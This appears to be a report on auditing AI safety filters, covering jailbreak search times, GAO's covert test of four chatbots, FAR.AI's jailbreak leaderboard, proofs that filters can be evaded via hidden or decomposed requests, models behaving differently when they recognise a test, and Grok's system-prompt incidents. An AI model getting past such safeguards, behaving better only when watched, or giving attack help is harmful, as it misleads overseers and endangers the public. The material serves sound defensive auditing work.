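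A short search can easily miss a bypass. Suppose experts need 40 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, and their chance of finding it is the same in every hour. The chance of finding nothing in h hours is then e^(−h/40), which is 78% for a 10-hour search and 8% for a 100-hour search. By the same reasoning that gave the 3/n limit for tests with no failures, h hours without success give 95% confidence only that the average time is more than h/3, or about 10 hours for a 30-hour search. In real searches the chance varies from hour to hour, because testers learn as they go and also run out of ideas.

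A prize for success, like the one Anthropic offered its invited testers, gives testers a reason to continue after the first refusals. It may also discourage them from sharing unfinished ideas that another tester could have completed.

The auditor also has to decide whether testers can see each filter's verdict. A tester who sees only a generic error message may spend hours rewording a request that the input filter has already accepted, without knowing that the output filter blocked the response. Seeing verdicts and scores speeds up the search, which helps when testers have a week to imitate attackers who have months. But an outsider would need longer without that information, so an auditor who wants to estimate an outsider's time should have a second team search without the verdicts.

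Account bans can end a search early. If the provider turns them off, as OpenAI did for AISI, testers can examine the filters more thoroughly but skip an obstacle that real attackers face. The best arrangement is to keep the accounts open and record when the provider would have closed each one. That time should include any delay for human review, because a ban that takes effect two days after a bypass does not prevent it.

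The rule for stopping also changes the result. A team that stops at its first success measures how long it takes to find one bypass, while a team that continues can learn whether the service has one weakness or many. Under either rule, the results should include unsuccessful searches. Suppose three of five testers find a universal jailbreak after 4, 6 and 9 hours, and the other two give up after 20 hours each. The average for the successful testers is 6.3 hours, but this leaves out the 40 hours the other two spent. If the chance of success is constant over time, dividing all 59 hours by the three successes gives an average of about 20 hours. The median for all five testers is 9 hours and doesn't depend on that assumption.

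### What to measure

Auditors should measure the time to the first universal jailbreak in total hours worked by everyone involved, not calendar days. The cost should include wages and tools as well as the provider's usage fees. Both figures are incomplete without the share of requests the jailbreak works on and the quality of the answers it obtains.

The share of requests on which a method works matters because attackers have different needs. Suppose someone planning a chemical attack needs ten correct answers and gets one try at each. If the results are independent, a method that works on 90% of requests would get all ten about 35% of the time, while one that works on 30% would almost never do so. Someone who wants a single fake nude can simply retry, so even the 30% method is a serious problem for the photo editor. The auditor should measure the share on requests not used to develop the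 method, because a method that fits those requests may fail on others.

A method can get past every filter and still produce little of use, because some bypasses make a model's answers worse, as Cunningham and colleagues found with science questions. Audits therefore need to check the quality of the answers separately.

### The US government's covert test

In spring 2026, GAO looked for ways past the filters of four chatbots without telling the companies. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it to examine how people could misuse commercial AI. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814), is dated 16 October 2026 and came out on 18 November.

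The investigators used surveys and web-traffic data to choose four widely used American services: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two to a scenario about a mass-casualty attack and two to a scenario about the electricity grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

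Safeguards on all four services responded by refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators got past them with common techniques, taking less than 12 hours per service to obtain information that could help someone carry out an attack. GAO notes that this time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

The companies' reactions to suspicious exchanges were slow or hard to interpret. One company suspended an investigator's account only after testing had ended, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Two others removed parts of chat histories, and the investigators could not tell whether this was a safety measure or an error. An auditor with access to the companies' logs could probably have found out.

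The investigators checked the information through research, site visits and interviews with experts. They judged the plans "largely viable", although they found mistakes, including inaccurate maps. They changed some of the checks for safety reasons and did not test every instruction. MeriTalk reports that they had assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. The experts' approval of a plan is therefore weaker evidence about the chatbot than approval of its unedited answers would have been.

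GAO withheld the prompts, the details of its methods and the name of the chatbot behind each result. This was sensible for a public report on such a dangerous subject, but outsiders cannot repeat the test or check whether a company has fixed the weakness. Anthropic asked for more detail to reproduce the results, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*.

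### The companies' replies

Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by misrepresenting a request's purpose, but said it could not verify the findings, according to AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). It also objected that the chatbots were tested on different scenarios. GAO agreed that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results could not support comparisons between chatbots.

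That objection is valid for rates and rankings, because one scenario per chatbot can't show whether 12 hours is typical or whether one service is safer than another. But a single success shows that safeguards can fail, and the investigators succeeded with all four chatbots.

Anthropic also objected that the test did not compare the chatbots' results with what people could find without a chatbot. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but says the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours "rather than weeks or months". The claim about weeks or months is unproven, because the investigators timed only the chatbots. They replied to Anthropic that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any gain in speed was outside their scope. GAO could have tested the claim by giving a second group the same task and time limit with only a search engine. Each group would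 have needed many people, because individuals differ so much in skill.

One company analysed more than 300 of the prompts and told the investigators that about a third had produced harmless answers, a third refusals and a third redirections to something less harmful, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Kevin Walsh of GAO replied that the investigators had still got the information they were after. The company's breakdown would look respectable on a benchmark, but when testers are searching for a way past the filters, the refusals are mostly a record of what they tried before they succeeded.

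SpaceXAI, the company now behind Grok, said it does not moderate all accounts the same way and that the paid American accounts in the test had a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. The results may therefore not apply to Grok's free accounts. But this is a weak defence of the safeguards, since an attacker can also buy a subscription.

All four companies said their products had improved since the test, and OpenAI offered some evidence. According to IBTimes UK, it reran the requests behind 325 responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. FedScoop reports that OpenAI thought three of the original responses fell short of its policies, and that the new model refused the prompts behind them. If those three were among the 325, they make up less than 1%, but an attacker may need only a few such answers.

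Nobody outside OpenAI verified the replay. Even if it is accurate, it shows only that the new model resists requests the investigators had adapted to the old model's answers. The investigators would have tried something else if the new model had refused. A better test would give the same team another 12 hours with GPT-6 Astra.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

GAO's approach is too slow for comparing many models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, used a mostly automated search instead. They collected 67 building blocks for bypasses, mainly from published research and online communities. These blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team tried 1,000 random combinations, plus 500 put together by one experienced red-teamer.

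The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Running every combination on every request would have been too expensive, so the researchers tested in three stages:

1. They tried each combination on 8 requests in each domain and kept it for that domain if it worked on at least 4.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests and kept those that worked on at least 12.
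3. They ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the domain. A combination that worked on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

The second stage removes most combinations that passed the first by luck. A combination with a true success rate of 30% has about a 19% chance of passing the first stage, but only a 3% chance of passing the second. The 72 requests in the last stage include the 32 from the earlier stages, which slightly favours combinations close to the 75% mark.

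| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in each domain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in each domain |

In these results from July 2026, skill made a large difference, even though the expert tried half as many combinations as the random search. Against Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. Against Gemini, the shares were 46% and 2%. The expert mostly succeeded in the same domains as the random search, so for these two models an auditor could have located the weak areas without an expert.

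A model's overall count can hide large differences between domains. The random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for Grok or Gemini. Ten of the expert's combinations worked in biology on the previous version, Grok 4.3, but none worked on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many weaknesses as Grok 4.3 or more. A company that announced only the improvement in biology would give a false impression of the new version.

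The dollar figures are useful for comparing models but are not what an ordinary attacker would pay. They cover usage fees for someone who already has FAR.AI's tools and tries each combination briefly before testing it thoroughly. For Grok, excluding biology, this attacker would spend $102 to $206 in a single domain, or $719 to $954 without the brief first check. Neither estimate includes wages or the cost of building the tools.

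Errors by the judge model probably made the search miss some jailbreaks. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the judge had missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If it missed successes at that rate for every combination, one that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not count as universal. The miss rate is unknown for the strongest models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, because people found no real successes among the 200 answers sampled from them.

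Timm and colleagues required answers to be detailed and relevant but did not check their accuracy. The leaderboard therefore measures how often safeguards fail, not how much the answers would help an attacker, though they cite research suggesting that bypasses no longer reduce the quality of answers from the most capable models. They also sent every request through the companies' programming interfaces, so the results may not hold for the apps.

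### Why one search fails where another succeeds

In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that it had found a bypass in every system it had tested, although the time needed to find one had risen from minutes to hours. FAR.AI later found none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but its search was easier to withstand than the Institute's, so the result does not necessarily mean that some systems have become secure.

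FAR.AI fixed its combinations in advance and did not adjust them in response to a model's answers. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because of their cost, but acknowledge that these can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The search therefore omitted attacks that may have been the most likely to work on the two models with no recorded jailbreaks.

Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations from FAR.AI's collection gives 95% confidence that they make up less than about 0.3% of it. With 100 million combinations, even this collection could still contain up to roughly 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

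FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 in the week of 29 June 2026 and found no universal jailbreak in any domain, whereas AISI's experts had earlier developed one for cyberattacks in six hours. The difference may reflect real improvement, because OpenAI changed the safeguards after AISI's test. It may equally show that experts who adapt to a system can find a bypass that a fixed list like FAR.AI's misses. FAR.AI could have separated the two explanations by running its list on the version that AISI had jailbroken.

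Because of the same difference, the $14,200 figure is a lower bound only for an attacker who draws random combinations from FAR.AI's list. Six hours of an expert's work at $200 an hour would cost $1,200. The figure is also the same for both models, so it does not show which is more secure.

AISI's trend is still good news about the safeguards, because the time needed to find a bypass rose even though experts usually get faster with practice. But the trend measures only the effort of discovering a method. Until the provider responds, other people can copy a published bypass in minutes.

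### Old attacks and narrow repairs

An auditor can save money by collecting bypasses from public forums and replaying them, but this tends to make the filters look stronger than they are. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to perform poorly because providers block widely circulated ones, so they wrote a new version using the same underlying technique. An auditor should do the same, and should record when each technique became public, since a service that resists only techniques more than a year old has passed an easy test.

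Counting bypasses can also mislead, because many may be variations on one idea. One good repair may stop ten bypasses that share a weakness, whereas unrelated bypasses may each need their own. The FAR.AI researchers account for this in their cost estimates by giving less weight to combinations that share building blocks, but they don't adjust their raw counts, such as the 385 for Grok.

A provider has an incentive to fix only the example bypass it receives, since this is quick and makes the original test pass. FAR.AI recommends turning each bypass into a reusable template for later tests. This catches a fix that blocks only one wording, but the provider may learn the template too, so the auditor also needs people who have not seen the original method to run a new search.

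For the photo editor, the auditor could recruit ten people with ordinary computer skills and give each four hours, new accounts and permission to use published methods. A method would count as a bypass if it produced a prohibited picture from at least 15 of 20 photographs that the testers had not used before, within the scope statement's limit of 20 attempts per photograph. After the provider's repair, ten different people would search under the same conditions. If the first group needed six hours of combined work to find a bypass and the second needed seven, the repair did very little to make bypasses harder to find. If the second group found nothing in all 40 hours, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that people like these would need more than about 13 hours on average to find a bypass, provided their chance of success stayed constant.

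## What testing cannot establish

More testers would make an estimate like the photo editor's 13 hours more precise. But some doubts remain no matter how long they test, because a filter may fail on a request that no tester thought of, and some harms leave no trace in the request or the output.

### Why no filter can judge every output

Many rules for AI systems concern what an output means or does, not which words it contains. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argued in *LLM Censorship* that no algorithm can apply such rules correctly to every possible output. Suppose a language model writes a program that runs a long calculation and deletes the user's files only if the calculation finishes. To decide whether the program is harmful, a filter has to determine whether the calculation will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Rice's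 theorem extends his result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that, for a model that can produce any finite text, an error-free filter exists only if the policy is *decidable*, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a text breaks it. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that ever perform a harmful action is not. If the policy is undecidable, a filter that stops every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

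Real systems limit the length of their outputs, so they have a finite number of possible outputs. A perfect filter therefore exists in principle as a complete list of forbidden outputs, though nobody may know how to write the list. The same is true of the photo editor, because a picture of a fixed size has a finite number of possible versions. Glukhov and colleagues accept that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but they cite virus detection as evidence that judging programs is still hard in practice.

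They also give an argument that does cover outputs of limited length. Suppose a model can encode its answer in any reversible way the user requests, and the output filter does not know which code the user can read. Any harmless-looking text could then be an encoded version of a forbidden one, so a filter that treats encoded and plain versions alike has to allow everything or nothing.

The best reply to Glukhov and colleagues' proof is that a filter can examine the request as well as the answer. Anthropic's exchange classifier does this, so it may detect when a user sets up a code. Glukhov and colleagues concede that their proof does not cover such filters. They also noted in 2023 that models often made mistakes when transforming text, but this is less reassuring now that models are more capable.

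### Requests hidden by cryptography

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter that uses little computation cannot always protect a more powerful model, if certain widely used cryptographic assumptions are true.

Their main proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, which is quick to create but slow to solve. One such puzzle asks for the result of

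> r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two large prime numbers and r is a random number. Whoever created the puzzle knows the primes and can use a shortcut. Anyone else has to square r again and again, t times, and using more computers doesn't speed this up.

In the proof, an attacker encrypts a forbidden request so that the puzzle's solution unlocks it, and hides the result in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model does not, and it cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. Ball and colleagues also proved versions for other settings:

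| Setting | Filters that fail | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The model can solve a puzzle hidden in the prompt | Prompt filters much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| The attacker and the model share a secret key | Any prompt filter too weak to break encryption | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| The model has a public key that the attacker can use | Any prompt filter too weak to break encryption | Public-key encryption is secure |
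| The model hides harm in its answer | Output filters, even some slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |

These theorems show only that models exist for which filtering fails. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their main proof is contrived, since it looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds, but argue that theoretical weaknesses have sometimes led to real attacks. In 2016, for example, thieves took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw that had once seemed only theoretical.

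Despite these proofs, an output filter could still catch an openly harmful answer to a hidden request, because the output theorem concerns harm that is itself hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model are not enough. Anthropic's 2026 filter instead reads the model's internal activity, but whether it would detect a hidden request of this kind is an open question.

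### Worst cases and usual failure rates

None of these proofs sets a minimum for how often a filter fails in ordinary use. Amer and colleagues show that, for any policy and any fixed pattern of use, some filter blocks every forbidden output while wrongly blocking an arbitrarily small share of permitted ones. The proof does not provide a practical way to build such a filter, but it means that the impossibility of a perfect filter cannot explain why a particular one misses 5% of prohibited requests.

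Imperfect filters can still greatly reduce risk, as Anthropic's 2025 filters did against the held-out attacks. A provider that gave up filtering because no filter can be perfect would lose that benefit.

A low average failure rate can still hide a serious risk from skilled attackers. Amer and colleagues express this as a minimum expected loss per request:

> expected loss ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the share of requests that come from an attacker, σ is the attacker's chance of success and λ is the least harm that a success causes. If attackers send 1 in 100,000 of a service's 10 million daily requests and succeed half the time, they obtain 50 prohibited outputs a day. Improving the filter's performance on everyone else's requests would not change that number.

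Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that policies set a tolerated error rate for a stated use and adversary. The photo editor's scope statement already does this with its 1% limit and 20 attempts. No audit could support a certificate that the editor "cannot produce" nudes.

For AI agents that operate software, a provider can sometimes avoid the problem by controlling actions instead of judging text. The operating system can refuse to delete a file when a program attempts it, even though no filter can tell for every program, from its code, whether it will make that attempt. This works perfectly if the operating system sees every action and can stop it. It doesn't help with the photo editor, because the harmful act there is delivering the picture, and someone still has to judge what it shows.

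### Permitted parts of a prohibited whole

A user can also split a prohibited task into requests that are each acceptable, then combine the answers elsewhere. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic attack. A filter that judges each request separately may make no mistakes and still fail to prevent the harm. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of people who obtained remote jobs under false identities. They asked a chatbot for cover letters and answers to interview questions, which honest applicants also request.

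The attack works only if the user knows which parts to request and how to combine them. Anyone can get all the letters of the alphabet from a chatbot, but arranging them into a dangerous recipe requires knowing the recipe. Glukhov and colleagues think the risk has to be assessed case by case, and recommend ordinary security measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

Monitoring an account over time can catch people whom a filter on single requests would miss. Suppose a weak detector flags 30% of an attacker's requests and 0.5% of an ordinary user's, and the provider investigates any account with at least three flags in 20 requests. If the flags are independent, the provider would investigate about 96% of attackers and only 1 in 7,500 ordinary users. The drawback is delay, because an attacker would send an average of ten requests by the third flag, seven of them unflagged.

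A provider can improve its monitoring by recording failed attempts to obtain harmful content. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) proposes separate labels for a user's harmful intent and for harmful content in the conversation. A security team could then find a user who keeps asking for help with harassment, even if the model always refuses.

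Attackers can spread their requests over many accounts. *TwinGate* (2026) describes a defence that looks for related requests across all of a service's traffic, and reports that it performs much better than filters that judge requests one at a time. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. They point out that if three accounts each request one part of a harmful task, the service's records look the same whether the accounts belong to one attacker or to three strangers. Better analysis of the requests can't distinguish the two cases.

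Whether a defence can work depends on how honest users behave. If they keep the same accounts for a long time, the service can treat requests from new accounts with more suspicion, but if they also arrive through new accounts, stricter blocking affects them as much as the attacker. Sun and colleagues proved that even the advantage from long-held accounts disappears when attackers can retry and learn from each refusal. For any low limit on false blocks, the attacker's chance of success approaches 100% as retries increase.

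The researchers tested this on 91 tasks, using 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts that the attacker needed. A defence was allowed to block at most 1% of these and 0.5% of unrelated requests. None of the ten defences stopped the attacks within those limits. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time with one attempt and always with two.

These results depend on attackers being able to open accounts the service cannot link, and the tests included only tasks in which each part is acceptable on its own. A task with one openly prohibited part would be easier to stop. Sun and colleagues suggest linking identities more reliably, making new accounts costly or controlling how people use the answers. Checking identities reduces privacy and excludes some honest users, so a provider may reasonably reserve it for the most dangerous subjects. The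 auditor can test the value of such measures by sending the parts of a task first from one account and then from several, and recording the time and money each new account takes.

### Facts outside the conversation

Some requests are acceptable from one person and harmful from another. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, includes a question about which documents someone needs to verify a person's identity. A notary might ask this to prepare a client for a signing, and an impersonator might ask it to plan identity theft.

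If a notary and an impersonator type the same words from similar accounts, a filter has no basis for treating them differently. If it blocks a random 30% of these questions, it wrongly blocks 30% of the notaries and misses 70% of the impersonators. For requests that look identical, the false block rate and the miss rate always add up to 100%, so a better classifier cannot reduce one without increasing the other. The provider has to choose how much to block by weighing how many people of each kind ask and how much harm each error does. If only one asker in 1,000 is an impersonator, blocking the question inconveniences 999 honest people to hinder one impersonator, who can probably find the answer elsewhere.

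The provider can ask users for more information, but they can lie. For a nude edit, an auditor can check that the photo editor asks for consent and records the answer. If the record is only a ticked box, it doesn't show whether the person in the photograph agreed. A confirmation sent to that person would be better evidence, provided the service can establish who the person is. The auditor could test the identity check by having one volunteer try to consent on behalf of another.

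It is even harder to check what a user does after receiving an output. Someone could ask the photo editor to put a colleague in a different coat, which breaks no rule, and then post the picture with a false claim about where the colleague had been. A filter can't inspect a caption that the user hasn't written yet. Amer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can identify every message that leads its reader to a harmful act, but only for an imaginary reader who carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They stress that this isn't a theorem about persuading real people. The photo editor's limit is simpler, because the service has no information about what the user plans to do.

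### Failures too rare for the test

A test that finds no failures can only put an upper limit on the failure rate, and a large service handles so many requests that a rate below that limit may still produce many failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to learn more from such tests by measuring how close each request came to failing.

They first estimated each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model gives a harmful answer if someone sends that request once. An auditor can estimate this by sending the same request many times, or calculate the chance of a particular answer from the model's word probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability in a set of requests tends to rise in a regular way as the set grows:

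> −log p(n) = c × n^(−k)

Here p(n) is the highest probability to expect among n requests. The constants c and k come from the ten requests in the test that were most likely to fail. In a hypothetical example with a k of about 0.125, the forecast might look like this:

| Number of requests | Highest chance that any one request fails | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
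| 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Forecast |

A test that sent each of the 1,000 requests once would probably find no failures. But the forecast is that a million requests would likely include at least one that fails about once in every 20 times it is sent.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly by calculating the probability of one particular harmful answer. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the test sizes they tried. The average error was a factor of about 50, so forecasts outside that range must often have been very wrong. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.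 Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a service look safer than it is.

The largest forecasts covered a thousand times as many requests as the tests behind them. Using the method for billions of requests would mean extending the pattern much further. The researchers think this would work, but did not have the resources to test it.

A greater problem is that the forecast treats future requests as a larger sample of the same kind as the test requests. Attackers who adapt to refusals send different kinds of requests, as do people who copy a newly published bypass. Against Grok 4.5, the combinations that FAR.AI's expert chose worked far more often than the random ones, so a forecast based on the random ones would have been little help in predicting the expert's results. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test adaptive attackers or changes in the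 kind of requests.

They also tested models without separate filters. If an input filter always blocks a request, that request's chance of failure is zero, and repeating it doesn't show how close it came to getting through. The filter's classifier scores might show this, if the provider shares them, but the auditor would have to check whether they follow a similar pattern.

Sending the photo editor 1,000 requests 100 times each would mean generating 100,000 pictures and still miss most failures that occur once in 1,000 attempts. The method is most useful for text models whose word probabilities are available, and for forecasting failures among ordinary users.

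### Models that recognise a test

A provider may treat a test account differently, and the model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) gave four open models the same requests in English and five Indian languages, with different notes attached. Telling the models that they were in a formal safety test raised refusals of harmful requests by 13.8 percentage points on average and refusals of harmless ones by 3.9. Telling them only that the service logged responses for quality purposes raised refusals of harmful requests by 2.5 points.

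This is good evidence that announcing a test can make these models look safer, but weaker evidence about realistic audits, where nobody tells the model it is being tested. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) studied cases in which a model itself mentioned that it might be being tested. They ran Qwen3-32B, an open model, 500 times on each of 55 harmful prompts, chosen because they often led the model to mention a test. The model refused 34.7% of the time when it mentioned no test, 42.6% when it wrote that the user might be testing its abilities, and 79.8% when it wrote that the user might be testing its limits.

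The gap may not mean that recognising a test caused the refusals, because the most suspicious prompts may produce both recognition and refusal. The researchers also inserted sentences about testing into the model's reasoning, but their paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect, so it does not establish whether recognition causes refusal.

In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified individual network units whose activity changed when a model wrote about being tested. When they held 5,000 of these units at their usual level, mentions of tests almost disappeared. In one model, QwQ-32B, refusals also fell, even in answers that would not have mentioned a test. The change in mentions explained only 4% to 10% of this fall, and about half of it occurred because the same units also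 contribute directly to refusal. A drop in refusals after such an intervention therefore does not reliably measure how much the model had been behaving well because it recognised a test. A 2026 study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, cited by Garg and colleagues, found that test recognition had only a limited effect on behaviour.

These experiments tested only the model's own refusals, not a separate filter. A simple classifier that scores pictures for nudity has no obvious way to behave better during an audit, though a filter that uses a reasoning model might.

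A test can misstate how many prohibited requests get through the whole pipeline if the model refuses them at a different rate in normal use. Suppose a model refuses 90% of prohibited requests in a test but only 76% in normal use, and the output filter misses 10% of the responses to the rest. Out of 1,000 prohibited requests, 10 would get through in the test and 24 in normal use, even though the filter worked equally well both times.

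An auditor can reduce the effect of test recognition by making test requests resemble ordinary ones and by testing the filters with a helpful-only model. The auditor can also send the same requests through the pipeline with and without a note announcing a safety test, then compare the results at each stage. If the note changes only the model's refusals, test recognition probably doesn't affect the filter's measured miss rate. If it also changes the filter's decisions, the auditor has to check whether the note's meaning or just the added text caused the change.

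## Using usage logs and incidents after release

Logs of real use avoid the problem of a system recognizing that it is being tested. They also show auditors which prohibited requests people make, how often they make them and which permitted requests the filters block. But a failure that the filters missed looks like any other completed request, so auditors cannot count failures from the log alone. In a staged test, auditors decide the correct result for each request in advance. They can also test rare, dangerous requests before any user has made them.

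Outsiders can study real use if a service publishes its outputs. AI Forensics' study of Grok drew on 50,000 posts that mentioned the chatbot between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026). AI Forensics used Google's Gemini model to estimate ages and reported that 2% of the images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Public posts are good evidence of what reached an audience, but they omit private pictures and most of what the filters blocked, so nobody can calculate the filters' miss rate from them.

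### What the log must contain

To trace a failure to a stage, the auditor needs the following entries for every request, including those that no filter blocked:

| Entry | What the auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Prompt and uploads, before and after any rewriting | Whether the rewriting caused the failure |
| Complete system prompt as sent, with its version | Whether the model received the approved instructions |
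| Versions of the model and filters, with thresholds | Whether the failure could happen again today |
| Each filter's score and decision, or a note that it did not run | Which stage failed |
| Output as generated and as delivered | Whether the filter's decision took effect |
| Later removal, with the time and reason | How long people could see the output |
| Warnings, suspensions and bans | Whether and when the provider acted on the account |

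Suppose the photo editor delivers a prohibited nude. If the output filter scored it 0.46 against a threshold of 0.5, the filter scored the picture too low. If the filter scored it 0.93 and marked it for blocking, the fault is in the software that delivered it anyway. If there is no score, the filter probably never ran. A log that records only blocks would look the same in the first and last cases.

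Systems that search the web or read other people's posts need fuller logs. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, recommends recording the origin of all external data the agent retrieves. It also warns that a six-month minimum for keeping logs may expire before anyone notices a slow attack. It says more research is needed on how to store less data while protecting it from tampering.

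The provider should also keep a record of changes. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a chronological, tamper-evident record that links each technical change to the people who own it, approved it or waived a requirement. If request logs show that the system prompt changed at 11 p.m., for example, the change record should show who changed it and who approved the change.

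### Estimating missed failures from a sample

Suppose people read 3,000 conversations, chosen at random from those no filter flagged, and find one failure. The best estimate is 333 failures per million conversations, but the 95% interval runs from about 8 to 1,860. For a service with 10 million unflagged conversations a day, that is about 80 to 18,600 missed failures.

The auditor can learn more from the same amount of reading by concentrating on conversations that scored just below the threshold. Suppose there are a million unflagged conversations, of which 10,000 scored between 0.2 and 0.5 and the rest scored lower. People read 2,000 from the higher group and find 60 failures, then read 1,000 from the lower group and find none.

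Dividing 60 by 3,000 would give a failure rate of 2%, which is far too high because the sample contains so many high-scoring conversations. To correct this, the auditor weights each failure by the inverse of its chance of selection:

> estimated failures = sum of 1/p over all the failures found

Here p is the chance that the sample includes that conversation. It is 2,000/10,000, or 0.2, in the higher group, so each failure there represents five. The estimate is therefore 60 × 5 = 300 failures per million. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a daily version of this method for posts on a platform. The risk score affects only which posts reviewers see, not whether a post counts as a violation. The method also weights posts by how often people view them, which would suit Grok's public pictures better than a count of conversations.

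The higher group's interval is now fairly narrow, at about 230 to 380 failures per million conversations overall. The lower group's failure rate is still uncertain, because finding no failures in 1,000 sampled conversations is consistent with a rate of 0.3%, or almost 3,000 failures among the group's 990,000 conversations. A single failure in that sample would have added 990 to the overall estimate and more than quadrupled it.

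For the lower group, the auditor could have a judge model read 30,000 conversations instead of having people read 1,000. If the judge flags 3%, people have 900 to check. If none of those is a real failure and the judge detects 90% of failures, the upper limit for the lower group falls to about 110 per million. The overall range is then roughly 230 to 490 per million, compared with 8 to 1,860 for the random sample, and people have read slightly fewer conversations. The 90% detection rate is the weak point, because failures that the filter scores low may also be hard for the judge to recognise. The auditor should therefore measure the judge's sensitivity on low-scoring failures from staged tests.

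The auditor also needs a sample of the flagged conversations to turn this estimate into a miss rate. If the filters correctly stopped 1,200 prohibited requests over the same period and missed 300, the miss rate is 300/1,500, or 20%. The range of 230 to 490 misses gives a miss rate of about 16% to 29%.

### Grok's system prompt in May and July 2025

At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed Grok's system prompt to make it give "a specific response on a political topic", Newsday (2025) reported. The change caused Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa even in answers about baseball, video games and a dog show. xAI took nearly two days to explain the change. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI acknowledged that the change had bypassed its code review. In February, xAI had also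 blamed an employee for an unapproved instruction, that time to censor criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump.

xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to prevent employees from changing them without review. It also planned a monitoring team that would work around the clock, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

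Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a software update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had added outdated instructions to the prompt. The company looked for the cause by testing the prompt with parts removed, and blamed three instructions: not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to match the tone of a post, and to reply like a human. xAI said these led Grok to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

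The update was live for about 16 hours. According to a copy of xAI's full statement on the website *groks instructies*, staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled the Grok account's replies at 3:13 p.m., at least three hours later. xAI later deleted the instructions and tested Grok again on simulations of the threads that had triggered the replies.

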